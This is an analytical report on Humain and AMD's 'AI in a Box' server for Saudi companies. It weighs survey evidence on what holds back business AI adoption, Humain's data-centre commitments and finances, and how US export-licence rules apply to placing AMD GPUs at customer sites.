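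Cisco (2025) published the Saudi results separately and did not say how many of the 8,000 managers worked in Saudi Arabia. An equal split among the 30 markets would give about 270. Even with a random sample of that size, the 29% could be off by about five points. Worldwide, 26% of organizations had robust GPU capacity and 83% planned to deploy agents, so Saudi organizations look much like those elsewhere.

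Cisco's announcements don't define "robust" or give the wording of the question. A bank that rents all the GPUs it wants might have answered either way, and a company that has never needed a GPU presumably counts as lacking them. Companies can also deploy agents without their own GPUs by paying for a model by the token. So the gap between 91% and 29% doesn't measure how many companies looked for computing power and couldn't get it.

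Many of the Saudi organizations seem to be doing well without robust GPU capacity. In the same survey, 68% reported gains in profitability, productivity and innovation from AI. If 71% lacked that capacity, the two shares add up to 139%, so at least 39% of the organizations must have lacked it and still reported gains. Managers in charge of AI strategy have a reason to report success, so the true overlap may be smaller.

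In the previous edition, Cisco (2025) reported that 31% of Saudi companies had the GPUs they needed for current and future AI work. The wording differs between editions, so the change from 31% to 29% probably means nothing. Half of the companies were spending 10% to 30% of their IT budgets on AI, and the returns fell short of their expectations.

Cisco sells networking and computing equipment for AI, and it is a founding investor in the venture that the figures helped to promote. It has an obvious interest in finding a shortage of equipment. To its credit, it also published figures that point to other problems. Worldwide, 64% of organizations struggled to bring their data together in one place. Cisco also compared all respondents with the 13% it judged best prepared for AI, which it calls "Pacesetters":

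| Share of organizations that | Best-prepared 13% | All |
|---|---|---|
| Have settled on their uses for AI | 77% | 18% |
| Have a plan for changing how staff work | 91% | 35% |
| Have networks that can expand at once for any AI project | 71% | 15% |
| Have a reliable process for finding and expanding uses | 62% | 13% |
| Are investing in new data center capacity within a year | 77% | 43% |

Cisco's leading group and the other organizations differ most in whether they know what they want AI for, and least in whether they are investing in data centers. The comparison is partly circular, because Cisco chose the leading group for its readiness. Still, it gives little reason to think that the other organizations mainly lack GPUs.

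Cisco's survey of chief executives is just as mixed. According to MENews247, 53% feared that limits in their infrastructure would hold them back. But the barrier to AI they named most often was poor or scattered data (34%). Even so, their top priority for 2026 was upgrading infrastructure, followed by training staff and deploying agents, according to Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*. "Infrastructure" can mean networks and security systems as well as GPUs.

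Saudi companies may run out of network capacity before they run out of GPUs. Middle East AI News' *AI activity is pushing Gulf networks toward breaking point* reports that 86% of Saudi organizations surveyed had reached the capacity limits of their office networks or expected to within two years. Agents are a large part of the reason, because they can send dozens of requests a second to databases and other programs. A server with more GPUs would not relieve a crowded office network, and could add traffic if it ran many agents.

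### Official figures on business use

The General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT), which does not sell hardware, runs a much larger survey. It found that 33.1% of Saudi establishments used AI in 2025 (Arab News, *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025*, 2026), up from 27.6% a year earlier (Arab News, *Saudi businesses step up AI use as adoption reaches 27.6%*, 2025).

Finance and insurance is one of the industries that Humain and AMD hope to sell to, and 52.9% of its firms already had some form of AI in 2025, before the box existed. That was well above average, and only information and communications was higher, at 61.1%.

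GASTAT's figure of a third is compatible with the 91% in Cisco's index because Cisco asked large organizations about their plans, while GASTAT asks businesses of every size what they used during the year. The 2024 edition of GASTAT's survey sampled 47,893 establishments, according to its *Methodology and Quality Report for ICT Access and Usage Statistics for Establishments* (2026). Interviewers approached every business with 50 or more employees and a selection of smaller ones, including those with a single worker. GASTAT weights the answers to represent all establishments, but calculates the AI share only among those that use the internet.

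GASTAT defines AI use broadly. Its questionnaire, the *Survey of ICT Access and Use by Establishments 2024*, lists seven purposes, including marketing, production, logistics and accounting, with examples ranging from customer support chatbots to drones that inspect a production line. A shop with a chatbot on its website counts the same as a bank that screens every payment for fraud, though the shop needs no computing power of its own.

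The questionnaire also doesn't include a question about why businesses don't use AI, though it does for some other technologies. Businesses that avoid cloud services can cite data security, the law, high cost or a lack of need, and those without connected devices can cite a lack of specialists. The questionnaire does cover whether businesses that don't use AI had difficulty hiring computing specialists, which would be useful evidence if GASTAT published the answers alongside the figures for AI.

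In 2025, 51.3% of establishments used cloud computing, mostly for office programs, email and file storage. More Saudi businesses are used to renting computing than to using AI, so renting would be a familiar way to start using AI. Only 25.4% of establishments used connected devices for maintenance, such as sensors that show when a machine needs repair. That figure covers all industries, and the share may well be higher among factories. But a manufacturer without such sensors has no readings to analyze, and would have to install them before a GPU could help with maintenance.

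### Why trials stall

Industry leaders say in Arab News's *Saudi Arabia moves from AI investment to implementation* (2026) that access to technology is no longer the biggest challenge. A survey of organizations in the six Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) countries, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, provides the best evidence of what the biggest challenge is now.

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in GCC countries* (2025), 84% of respondents said their organizations used AI in at least one part of the business, up from 62% in 2023. Only 31% said they were expanding it across the organization or had already done so. According to EnterpriseAM, another 54% were still experimenting or running small trials, and 15% had not adopted AI. Just 11% had expanded AI and credited it with at least 5% of their earnings.

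These percentages come from a small survey. McKinsey's breakdown by industry adds up to 108 organizations that use AI, which implies about 130 respondents. The successful 11% would then be around 14 organizations across six countries. McKinsey doesn't give separate results for Saudi Arabia.

McKinsey asked these organizations about three areas: staff and how they are organized, technology and data, and the effort to change how people work. In each area, 11 of the 13 respondents from successful organizations said they were strong. Among the rest, 37% said so for technology and data, and 41% for managing change. McKinsey groups technology with data, so a lack of computing power could be part of the weakness there. One executive of a Gulf conglomerate said that many firms lack the capital for the "automated equipment and infrastructure" needed to act on an AI system's recommendations. If a production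 line can't be adjusted, for example, a company saves nothing when a model finds a better setting for it.

In the interviews, executives repeatedly described resistance to change as the main barrier. They said staff thought their existing procedures were best and had to be persuaded that AI would make their work easier. In The National's *Most Gulf companies stuck in pilot purgatory when using AI* (2025), Karan Soni, who co-wrote the report, also pointed to a shortage of talent. In an earlier McKinsey survey, described in Business Chief's *GCC companies lagging on AI opportunity, says McKinsey*, 37% of respondents named organization and talent as their biggest challenge, compared with 26% for data and technology, and 70% said they lacked the AI talent they needed.

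Soni told The National that pilots are easy and cheap, while expanding them is very difficult. This is a problem for Amin's advice to start small. Most Gulf organizations in the survey had already started without AI in a Box, and got stuck later. A machine that makes the first trial easier would help the 15% that hadn't begun. The others need help getting from a trial to everyday use, and it is unclear whether Humain can provide it.

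The box might help with one barrier, cybersecurity, which 68% of respondents named, more than any other, according to EnterpriseAM. A bank may run a successful trial with invented customer records and then find that its security team won't let it send real ones to an outside provider. A machine on the bank's own premises could remove that objection, provided the bank could secure it.

The next barrier on the list is inaccurate output, at 53%. A small machine could make this problem worse, because a company that moves from a leading closed model to a smaller open-weight one may get more wrong answers. McKinsey presents both barriers as risks of generative AI, so respondents may not have been able to choose a lack of computing power, and their answers don't prove that they had enough of it.

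Large oil companies are a separate case. Saudi Aramco, which owns part of Humain, has used decades of operating data to build a model with 250 billion parameters for analyzing drilling plans and geological records. A company like that may well need more computing power, but it clearly already has data, specialists and a use for AI. In the oil industry, the box would make more sense for the smaller firms that supply and service the producers.

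Some surveys are more positive. Saudi companies are seeing "tangible returns" from AI, according to TradeArabia's *Saudi firms see strong AI returns amid workforce overhaul, says survey* (2026). The polling firm YouGov surveyed senior IT managers in the kingdom for SAP, which sells business software with AI features. As with Cisco's 68%, respondents were judging their own projects in a survey that a seller paid for. McKinsey used a much harder test, asking what share of earnings came from AI.

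### More use worldwide, but no more companies with profits from it

Companies elsewhere have also struggled to turn AI into profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's worldwide survey of 1,719 people, conducted from May 4 to June 8, 2026. The share of respondents whose organizations were expanding AI across the business rose from 38% to 44% in a year. But the share reporting any positive effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, and only about 6% credited AI with a significant effect of at least 5%.

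Individuals did much better than their employers, with 80% of respondents saying AI had made them more productive. Both findings can be true, because an engineer who writes an inspection report in one hour instead of three earns the company nothing extra unless the engineer inspects more equipment or the company needs fewer engineers. More computing power alone wouldn't close the gap if, as Tinkoff believes, that depends on managers redesigning the work.

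The unchanged 37% is the share of organizations that report an effect from AI. It can stay the same even if the effect grows at each of them, so it doesn't prove that AI brings companies nothing. Respondents also reported savings in particular departments, most often in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. The savings in manufacturing are encouraging for Humain and AMD, which want to sell to manufacturers.

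In the survey's one direct measure of whether computing is a constraint, about 20% of respondents said that operating costs, including the cost of tokens, had limited their use of AI. Companies that haven't started using AI can't have run into this limit, so these respondents have already found uses for it and would use it more if it were cheaper. A machine with a fixed cost might suit some of them.

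Larger organizations were also more likely to be expanding their use of agents. Among those with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue, the share doing so rose from 27% to 40%, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. This suggests that smaller companies lack something they need, which could be affordable computing but could equally be specialists or managers with time to spare. Tinkoff and colleagues don't separate these explanations.

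The shortage of skills may shrink as AI improves. Thirty-two percent of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. An executive in McKinsey's Gulf survey said AI already did more than 90% of the heavy work of creating new AI uses. If that becomes common in Saudi Arabia, a manufacturer with two capable programmers could do what once took a team, and would need more computing power to do it. That would weaken the skeptics' argument, though someone would still have to choose the right problem and get the staff to use the result.

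### Humain also sells advice and training

Humain acts as if its customers need more than machines. It has partnered with McKinsey to help Saudi organizations turn early AI experiments into better results. According to McKinsey, its consultants look for promising uses and change how a client's staff work, its AI division QuantumBlack designs and installs the systems, and Humain supplies the infrastructure and applications. The software consultancy Thoughtworks may provide more engineers. Tom Isherwood, a senior partner at McKinsey, said that getting value from AI takes good technology but "also demands rethinking how work gets done".

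On November 12, 2026, less than three months after the launch of AI in a Box, Humain added a training program called HUMAIN+. According to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN launches new programme to build next-gen AI Talent* (2026), the program is for individuals and organizations and aims to turn "AI awareness into practical capability".

The buyers that AMD described after LEAP have yet to work out where to start, which also suggests that computing power is not what Saudi companies lack. These buyers have no purpose for the machine yet, but AMD presents it as part of the remedy. It might be, if it came with a few finished applications that a bank or factory could try in the first week. A server without applications would not help them find a use for it.

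This suggests that Humain sees a lack of skills and clear purposes as a real obstacle for at least some customers, but it doesn't show that computing power is plentiful. A company with a lot of computing power to sell has good reason to teach people how to use it. Humain's Nvidia cloud was also nearly full at its launch, so at least some customers in the kingdom want more GPUs than are available.

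McKinsey also has a commercial interest in its findings. It sells advice on how companies organize their staff and change the way they work, and its survey found that most companies are weak in both. It now uses that survey to promote its work with Humain. Cisco likewise found a shortage of what it sells. McKinsey's finding is still somewhat more convincing, because Cisco's own figures on data and on plans for changing how staff work agree with it.

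A company can find out which shortage it has by renting one GPU during working hours for a month, which costs $640 at the price assumed earlier, and giving one department a model to use. If the staff use it so much that answers slow down, the company needs more computing power. If they stop using it after a week, or nobody can find the documents it is supposed to search, a bigger machine won't help.

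### Similar machines, and customers for the box

Other companies sold AI as a ready-made machine before Humain and AMD did. Chinese companies have sold servers with DeepSeek's open-weight models already installed since 2025, and Dell and HPE sell packaged AI systems to businesses in many countries. The number of units sold or customers signed is a poor measure of success for any of these products, because it includes any servers that buyers never use. Better measures would be how many hours a day the machines work after six months and how many buyers have ordered a second one. A Saudi company could ask Humain to introduce it to an existing customer, who could say how much they use their machine and whether they have ordered another.

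Demand in China would be a weak guide to demand in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models to companies in China, so a Chinese buyer gives up less by choosing a machine that runs only open-weight models. The experience of Dell's and HPE's customers is a closer comparison, because they can usually choose between a closed model in the cloud and a machine of their own.

No Saudi company appears to have been publicly named as a buyer or tester of AI in a Box by early December 2026. Arab News named none in its launch report, nor did AMD in its post after the fair. The customers that AMD, Cisco and Humain mentioned on August 31 rent computing power from the large MI355X installation, so they are evidence of demand for Humain's cloud.

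Three months is a short time for a company to choose, test and install a server, and many buyers never announce such purchases. A bank, for example, may not want to reveal what equipment it uses. But Humain publicized its work with Adobe and the Ministry of Commerce, so it would probably have announced a well-known first customer for the box too.

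## Whether Humain and AMD can supply the machines

A Saudi company that wants AI in a Box depends on Humain and AMD to build it, maintain it and get American permission for the chips. The two companies have not announced any deliveries of it yet. For bigger projects, they have announced hundreds of megawatts (MW) of computing capacity since May 2025 and have installed a small part of it so far.

### What they promised and what they have installed

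AMD (2025) announced its first agreement with Humain on May 13, 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf. The two companies would invest up to $10 billion and install 500 MW of AI computing over five years. Humain would provide the data centers, power and fiber connections, and AMD would provide the chips and software. The sites would stretch from Saudi Arabia to the United States, so the kingdom would not necessarily get all 500 MW.

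AMD also expected "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, but reaching it takes only about 435 of AMD's MI350P cards at the 8-bit speed AMD gives for them. The companies may have reached multi-exaflop capacity on time at sites abroad, where AMD said work had already begun. They did not announce a large working installation in Saudi Arabia until the end of August 2026.

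Cisco joined them in November 2025. AMD (2025) described a joint venture that would install up to 1 gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) by 2030. It would begin operating in 2026, and its first phase would be 100 MW of AMD's MI450 chips. Amin told Reuters (*AMD, Cisco, and Saudi’s Humain launch AI joint venture*) that Luma AI, a startup whose models generate video, had contracted for the entire 100 MW. Construction had not started. Humain leads the venture, while AMD and Cisco hold minority stakes and share the profits and losses. Middle East AI News treats the $10 billion from May as part of this venture, so the 500 MW and the 1 GW probably overlap.

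The MI355X installation went live on August 31, 2026. The venture would add as much as 250 MW of AMD's newer MI400 series, starting in the second half of 2027.

| Announced | Plan | Date given | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | "Multi-exaflop" computing | Early 2026 | Unclear |
| May 2025 | 500 MW | Within five years | A few percent, if 13,000 GPUs arrive in 2026 |
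| November 2025 | 100 MW of MI450 chips for Luma AI | Operations from 2026 | Absent from the August update |
| November 2025 | Up to 1 GW | 2030 | "On track", according to the companies |
| August 2026 | 13,000 AMD GPUs | During 2026 | Some running, final number unknown |
| August 2026 | Up to 250 MW of MI400 chips | From the second half of 2027 | Not yet due |

Amin's 13,000 GPUs would draw 18.2 MW if all of them were MI355X chips running at their full 1.4 kilowatts. In the eight-GPU Supermicro server from the cost example, the CPUs, memory, network equipment and fans can draw up to another 7.75 kilowatts. The 1,625 such servers needed to hold the GPUs would therefore draw up to about 31 MW before cooling, roughly 6% of the capacity promised in May 2025 and 3% of the joint venture's goal.

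### The missing first phase

The MI355X installation can't be the 100 MW that Luma AI ordered, at least as the companies first described it, because the installation uses an older chip and draws less than a third of the power. AMD, Cisco and Humain mentioned neither the 100 MW nor Luma AI in their August release.

The companies called the 250 MW the venture's "next phase", which suggests they now count the MI355X installation as the first. They haven't explained what happened to the original 100 MW. It may have become part of the 250 MW, since the MI450 belongs to the same generation as the MI400 series. If so, chips that Luma AI could have expected from 2026 will arrive in late 2027 at the earliest. Luma AI might also have changed its order or moved it elsewhere.

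The order from Luma AI, the venture's first customer, was weak evidence of outside demand. Humain led a $900 million investment round in the startup, according to a headline in Middle East AI News.

Deliveries of the box could be quick even if the data center program is slow. A new data center needs a building and a large grid connection, while a small machine can go into a room that already has power. The box also needs few chips. A hundred customers with eight GPUs each would need 800, about 6% of the number Amin promised for 2026.

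Small orders could still wait behind large ones, because AMD is supplying far bigger buyers, including Anthropic. Memory may be the part in shortest supply. In the legal warning in its August release, AMD listed memory among the components whose availability could affect its plans, which it had not done in its release nine months earlier. Such warnings are mostly standard wording, but this addition matters for a GPU that needs 144 or 288 gigabytes of memory.

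Maintenance is harder to judge. The MI355X installation is good evidence that Humain can run AMD servers in a data center with its own technicians nearby. But a factory in Jubail whose machine fails outside working hours needs someone to bring the right part, and Humain has no public record of providing that service for AI servers. Its other commitments are also growing. In October it added 84 MW of Nvidia computing, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That order alone is larger than the whole AMD installation is likely to be at the end of 2026.

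### Where Humain's money comes from

The sovereign wealth fund PIF paid for most of Humain's early growth and now wants its companies to rely less on its money. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has been "explicit" about this. He said Humain's planned share listing was partly about "funding discipline".

Amin said in October 2025 that he wanted to list Humain in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and he has since begun assembling a team to prepare for the listing. By September 2026, Humain had not announced a firm timetable or the size of the offering, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Davis thinks the timing will be awkward because Humain would be raising money from the public in the middle of construction, with most of its spending still to come.

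Other money is arriving sooner. Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026 for its stake. In November the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to provide $667 million for GPUs, substations and grid connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The deals were the first under a January framework that could provide up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of data centers. Humain also wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund from Saudi and foreign investors. AirTrunk, a data center company that the American investment firm Blackstone owns with a Canadian pension fund, agreed in 2025 to develop sites with Humain. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) put the initial investment at about $3 billion.

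The plans cost much more than this. The May 2025 agreement implies a price of up to $20 million per megawatt ($10 billion ÷ 500). At that price, 250 MW would cost $5 billion, of which the infrastructure fund's framework would cover less than a quarter, and three gigawatts would cost $60 billion. The real price could be well below that maximum, but lenders and customers would still have to provide most of the money. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the kingdom as a whole needs up to $42 billion by 2030, $32 billion of it debt, even if only about half of the announced data centers go ahead.

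Humain told Bloomberg that the fighting between the United States and Iran had not changed its schedule. But drones have hit data centers in the UAE, so lenders may want a higher interest rate or a signed customer contract before lending.

AI in a Box needs very little of this money. If Humain leased out a hundred servers at the $400,000 assumed in the cost example, it would have to pay $40 million up front, or about 1.5% of Aramco's cash. With the state's backing, Humain is unlikely to go bankrupt and leave customers without support. It is more likely to drop a small product that sells poorly as it prepares for a listing. A buyer who expects to use the machine for four or five years should therefore make sure the contract says who would update the software if Humain stopped selling the product.

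### Aramco as owner and customer

Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain in the autumn of 2026 (Arab News, *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*, November 1, 2026). PIF keeps 51%. Aramco is contributing some of its own AI and digital businesses as well as cash.

Aramco is also likely to be one of Humain's largest customers. When it announced the plan in October 2025, PIF (2025) expected Aramco to use Humain's infrastructure to turn AI into industrial applications. This is an advantage for Humain because an owner with refineries, pipelines and decades of operating data can test a product under hard conditions and pay for the work. For example, Aramco could try AI in a Box at a remote gas plant, and Humain's engineers would learn how dust and heat affect the product before selling it to anyone else.

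Aramco now has a financial interest in buying from Humain, so an Aramco order would be much weaker evidence that other companies want the product than an order from a private bank with no stake in either company.

Smaller oil companies might also hesitate. A drilling contractor that bids for Aramco's work keeps its costs and margins secret from Aramco, its biggest customer. If it stored those figures on a machine that Humain administers, Humain could in principle read them, and Aramco owns half of Humain. Humain could address this by giving the contractor the only administrator account, or by letting an outside auditor check the access logs. But a contractor may also feel pressure to buy Humain's products because of Aramco's stake, and such sales would be weak evidence of the box's merits.

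### Two targets for 2030

In September 2026 Humain was aiming for 1.9 GW of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to Fortune. By November the figure was 3 GW of AI data center capacity, according to Arab News. Neither publication explained the difference.

Part of the difference may arise because the figures count different things. A data center needs power for cooling and other equipment as well as for its computers. In the cost example, air conditioning raised a server's power use by a third. At that ratio, 1.9 GW of computers would need a data center of about 2.5 GW, which still leaves half a gigawatt unexplained. Humain may have raised its target after getting Aramco's money, or it may now include space that it rents to customers who bring their own chips. These are guesses, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the plans have grown by more than half.

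The separate agreements probably overlap, so adding them up doesn't help. Humain's venture with a subsidiary of the phone company STC is also for up to 1 GW, and according to EnterpriseAM it will start with 250 MW and build the rest only if customers sign contracts. The AMD plan for 2027 and the infrastructure fund's framework are for 250 MW as well. All three could be for the same buildings, with STC providing the site, the fund providing part of the money and AMD providing the chips, or they could be separate projects.

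Both targets are very ambitious. The higher one is more than six times the capacity of all Saudi data centers in early 2026. But supplying a few hundred small machines for AI in a Box doesn't depend on Humain reaching it.

### Which AMD chips need a US license

Humain and AMD's ability to supply the machines depends on the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which countries and companies may receive advanced American chips. Its rules sort countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 consists mostly of close allies, D:4 of countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

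According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS requires a license for the most advanced AI chips in countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, unless a country is also in A:5 or A:6. Saudi Arabia has long been in D:4 and is not in A:5, so exporters need a license to send such chips there or to transfer them between users inside the kingdom (an "in-country transfer").

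The rules define the chips by performance instead of by name. The main measure is "total processing performance":

*Total processing performance = trillions of calculations per second × bits per number*

In October 2023 Commerce set the threshold for its top category, 3A090.a, at 4,800. The MI350P, the smallest current Instinct card, does 2,300 trillion calculations per second with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 2,300 by 8 gives 18,400, nearly four times the threshold. The MI350X and MI355X are at least twice as powerful as the MI350P. Unless Commerce has raised the threshold a great deal since 2023, all the Instinct chips Humain might plausibly use in the box need an export license for Saudi Arabia. So does a complete server containing them, which falls under a related category, 4A090.

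A slightly weaker GPU might not avoid the problem, because a second tier of the rules, 3A090.b, covers some less powerful chips. Humain could look for a GPU below both tiers, but would have to give up the Instinct line it has advertised.

### What Humain may buy

In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42, an AI company in the UAE, got the same allowance. The limit is on computing power, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025), so AMD's chips can presumably count toward it. Commerce did not publish a conversion rate.

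A rough estimate suggests that the allowance is too small for Humain's plans. A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs and draws up to about 150 kilowatts, so 35,000 GPUs would need up to about 73 MW. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two GPUs, and 35,000 of those would need up to about 146 MW. The 250 MW of AMD chips that Humain plans from 2027 would exceed either amount, even without its Nvidia clouds. Humain will therefore need more licenses unless it already has them, which is possible because Commerce doesn't normally publish individual licenses.

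Five hundred boxes with two MI350P cards each would use less than 3% of the allowance, even if Commerce counted each of the 1,000 cards as a full GB300.

The conditions on the chip exports matter more than the quantity. Commerce required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor them continuously, but it didn't publish the requirements. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (January 2026), from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, urged the government to make them public as part of a clear plan for AI exports to the Gulf.

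The terms Commerce set that same month for chip sales to China suggest what such requirements can look like. According to the Federal Register, the company that receives the chips must check who its customers are and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. Washington trusts Saudi Arabia more than China, so Humain's terms may be looser, but a duty to know who is using the chips would be an obvious one to include.

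### Why the UAE's exemption would not cover a bank

The UAE has had better access since July 10, 2026, when BIS moved it from Country Group D:4 to A:5. But BIS still requires a license for advanced AI chips in the UAE and exempts only certain buyers.

| Buyer | In the UAE | In Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | No license needed | License needed |
| National AI company | No license for G42 and its subsidiary Core42 until April 6, 2027 | Humain has approval for a limited amount |
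| Private bank or factory | License needed unless BIS approves the company by name | License needed |

BIS also exempted eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with their subsidiaries in the UAE. For every exempt shipment, the final recipient and all end users must be on the approved list. A bank in Dubai that wanted its own AI server would have to apply, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide.

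Saudi Arabia wants similar treatment. Mohammed Soliman, an AI specialist at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". G42's exemption expires in April unless G42 becomes an American company or BIS extends its approval, and its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to US firms. Aramco's investment doesn't bring Humain closer to that model, because the company remains entirely Saudi-owned.

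Even if Saudi Arabia got the same deal as the UAE, AI in a Box would still be subject to licensing. The exemption for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations, so BIS would have to approve Humain by name. If a manufacturer then used the box on its own premises, it would also be an end user and need its own approval. This arrangement suits a few large data center operators but is a poor fit for a product that Humain hopes to sell to many ordinary companies.

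### The November 2026 rule on remote access

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule covering companies that use American chips over the internet. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop companies that can't import restricted chips from renting them in a third country instead. The rule took effect on November 19.

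The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) interim final rule on remote access requires a license when a data center anywhere in the world provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get one, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Online retailers' and social networks' recommendation systems are exempt. BIS also scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration that it had never enforced. The license requirement for D:4 countries remains, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

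The threshold for a significant amount is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 650 MI350P cards at 18,400 each. Fewer cards would reach it if BIS measured their performance using lower-precision number formats. A box with two or eight cards is far below the threshold. Humain's cloud exceeds it by a wide margin, so Humain has to know how much of that cloud Chinese companies are using. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share work and data as one system. Humain would have to consider this if it connected hundreds of boxes into a common pool.

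An older rule matters more for the box. Companies with headquarters or a parent in China need a license to receive advanced chips, wherever they are. For example, a parts factory near Jeddah owned by a Chinese carmaker may be a Saudi company under Saudi law, but Humain could not sell it a box without a license. Each sale would therefore require a check on who ultimately owns the buyer, which takes considerable work for some family businesses and investment funds.

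### Machines at many customers' sites

Supplying the machines then depends on whether Humain's license lets it place chips in other companies' buildings. Neither Commerce nor Humain has published terms that settle this. If Humain bought the chips under its own license and sold a box to a bank, the bank would become a new end user, and the sale would probably count as an in-country transfer. The license might allow such transfers to approved customers, require a report for each one, or forbid them.

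A hosted box would raise fewer questions. If Humain kept the machine in its own data center and the bank used it over a private connection, the chips would stay with the company that Commerce approved. The bank would be a cloud customer, like those already using Humain's MI355X service. Export rules may be one reason Humain and AMD have not said where the box will be located, though no one at either company has suggested this.

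Security is a good reason to keep advanced chips in a few large data centers. An inspector can visit one building, count 13,000 GPUs and compare the serial numbers with the shipping records. If the chips were spread across 500 customers, inspectors would have to make 500 visits, to companies with very different locks, guards and record-keeping. The MI350P adds to the risk because it is a plug-in card for an ordinary server, and someone could unscrew it in minutes and carry it out in a bag. If a customer went bankrupt, a liquidator unaware of US export rules might sell the server to the highest bidder. Small losses at many sites could add up to a large one without anyone noticing.

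But two cards are little use for training a leading AI model, which takes thousands. A smuggler would have to steal from hundreds of companies to collect as many as one corrupt data center manager could divert in a single truck. Renting chips is easier still, which is what worried BIS in November. Companies also tend to notice when an expensive machine stops responding. Humain could lower the risk further by leasing the boxes and keeping ownership of the chips, checking its customers, and having each machine regularly report that its GPUs are in place.

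The reply is fairly convincing for machines with a few cards sold to trustworthy buyers such as banks, which already track their equipment closely. It is less convincing for large numbers of eight-GPU servers, and it doesn't help if the license limits Humain's chips to named buildings. Commerce might compromise by letting Humain install boxes only at sites that pass a security check. That would suit a refinery with fences and guards better than a small trading company.

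Monitoring also has a drawback for the customer. A company may want its own machine precisely so that nobody outside can connect to it, but if Humain has to prove to Washington where each GPU is and who is using it, the box can't be completely isolated. A signal containing only serial numbers and a location would reveal little. A record of users would be more sensitive, and a bank would have to check that it complied with Saudi data rules.

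Export rules would still apply to the machine after the sale. An owner could need permission to move it to a branch in Bahrain, which would be a re-export, or to sell it to another Saudi company, which would be an in-country transfer. The possible need for permission lowers the machine's resale value, which makes it more expensive to own. A replacement GPU from abroad would also need to be covered by a license, so a repair could take longer than the owner expects.

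A buyer can't resolve any of this alone but can use the contract to shift the risk to Humain. The contract could require Humain to confirm in writing that it has US permission to install the machine at the buyer's address and to supply spare parts. It could also entitle the buyer to a refund, or to equivalent capacity in Humain's cloud, if the US government withdraws that permission.
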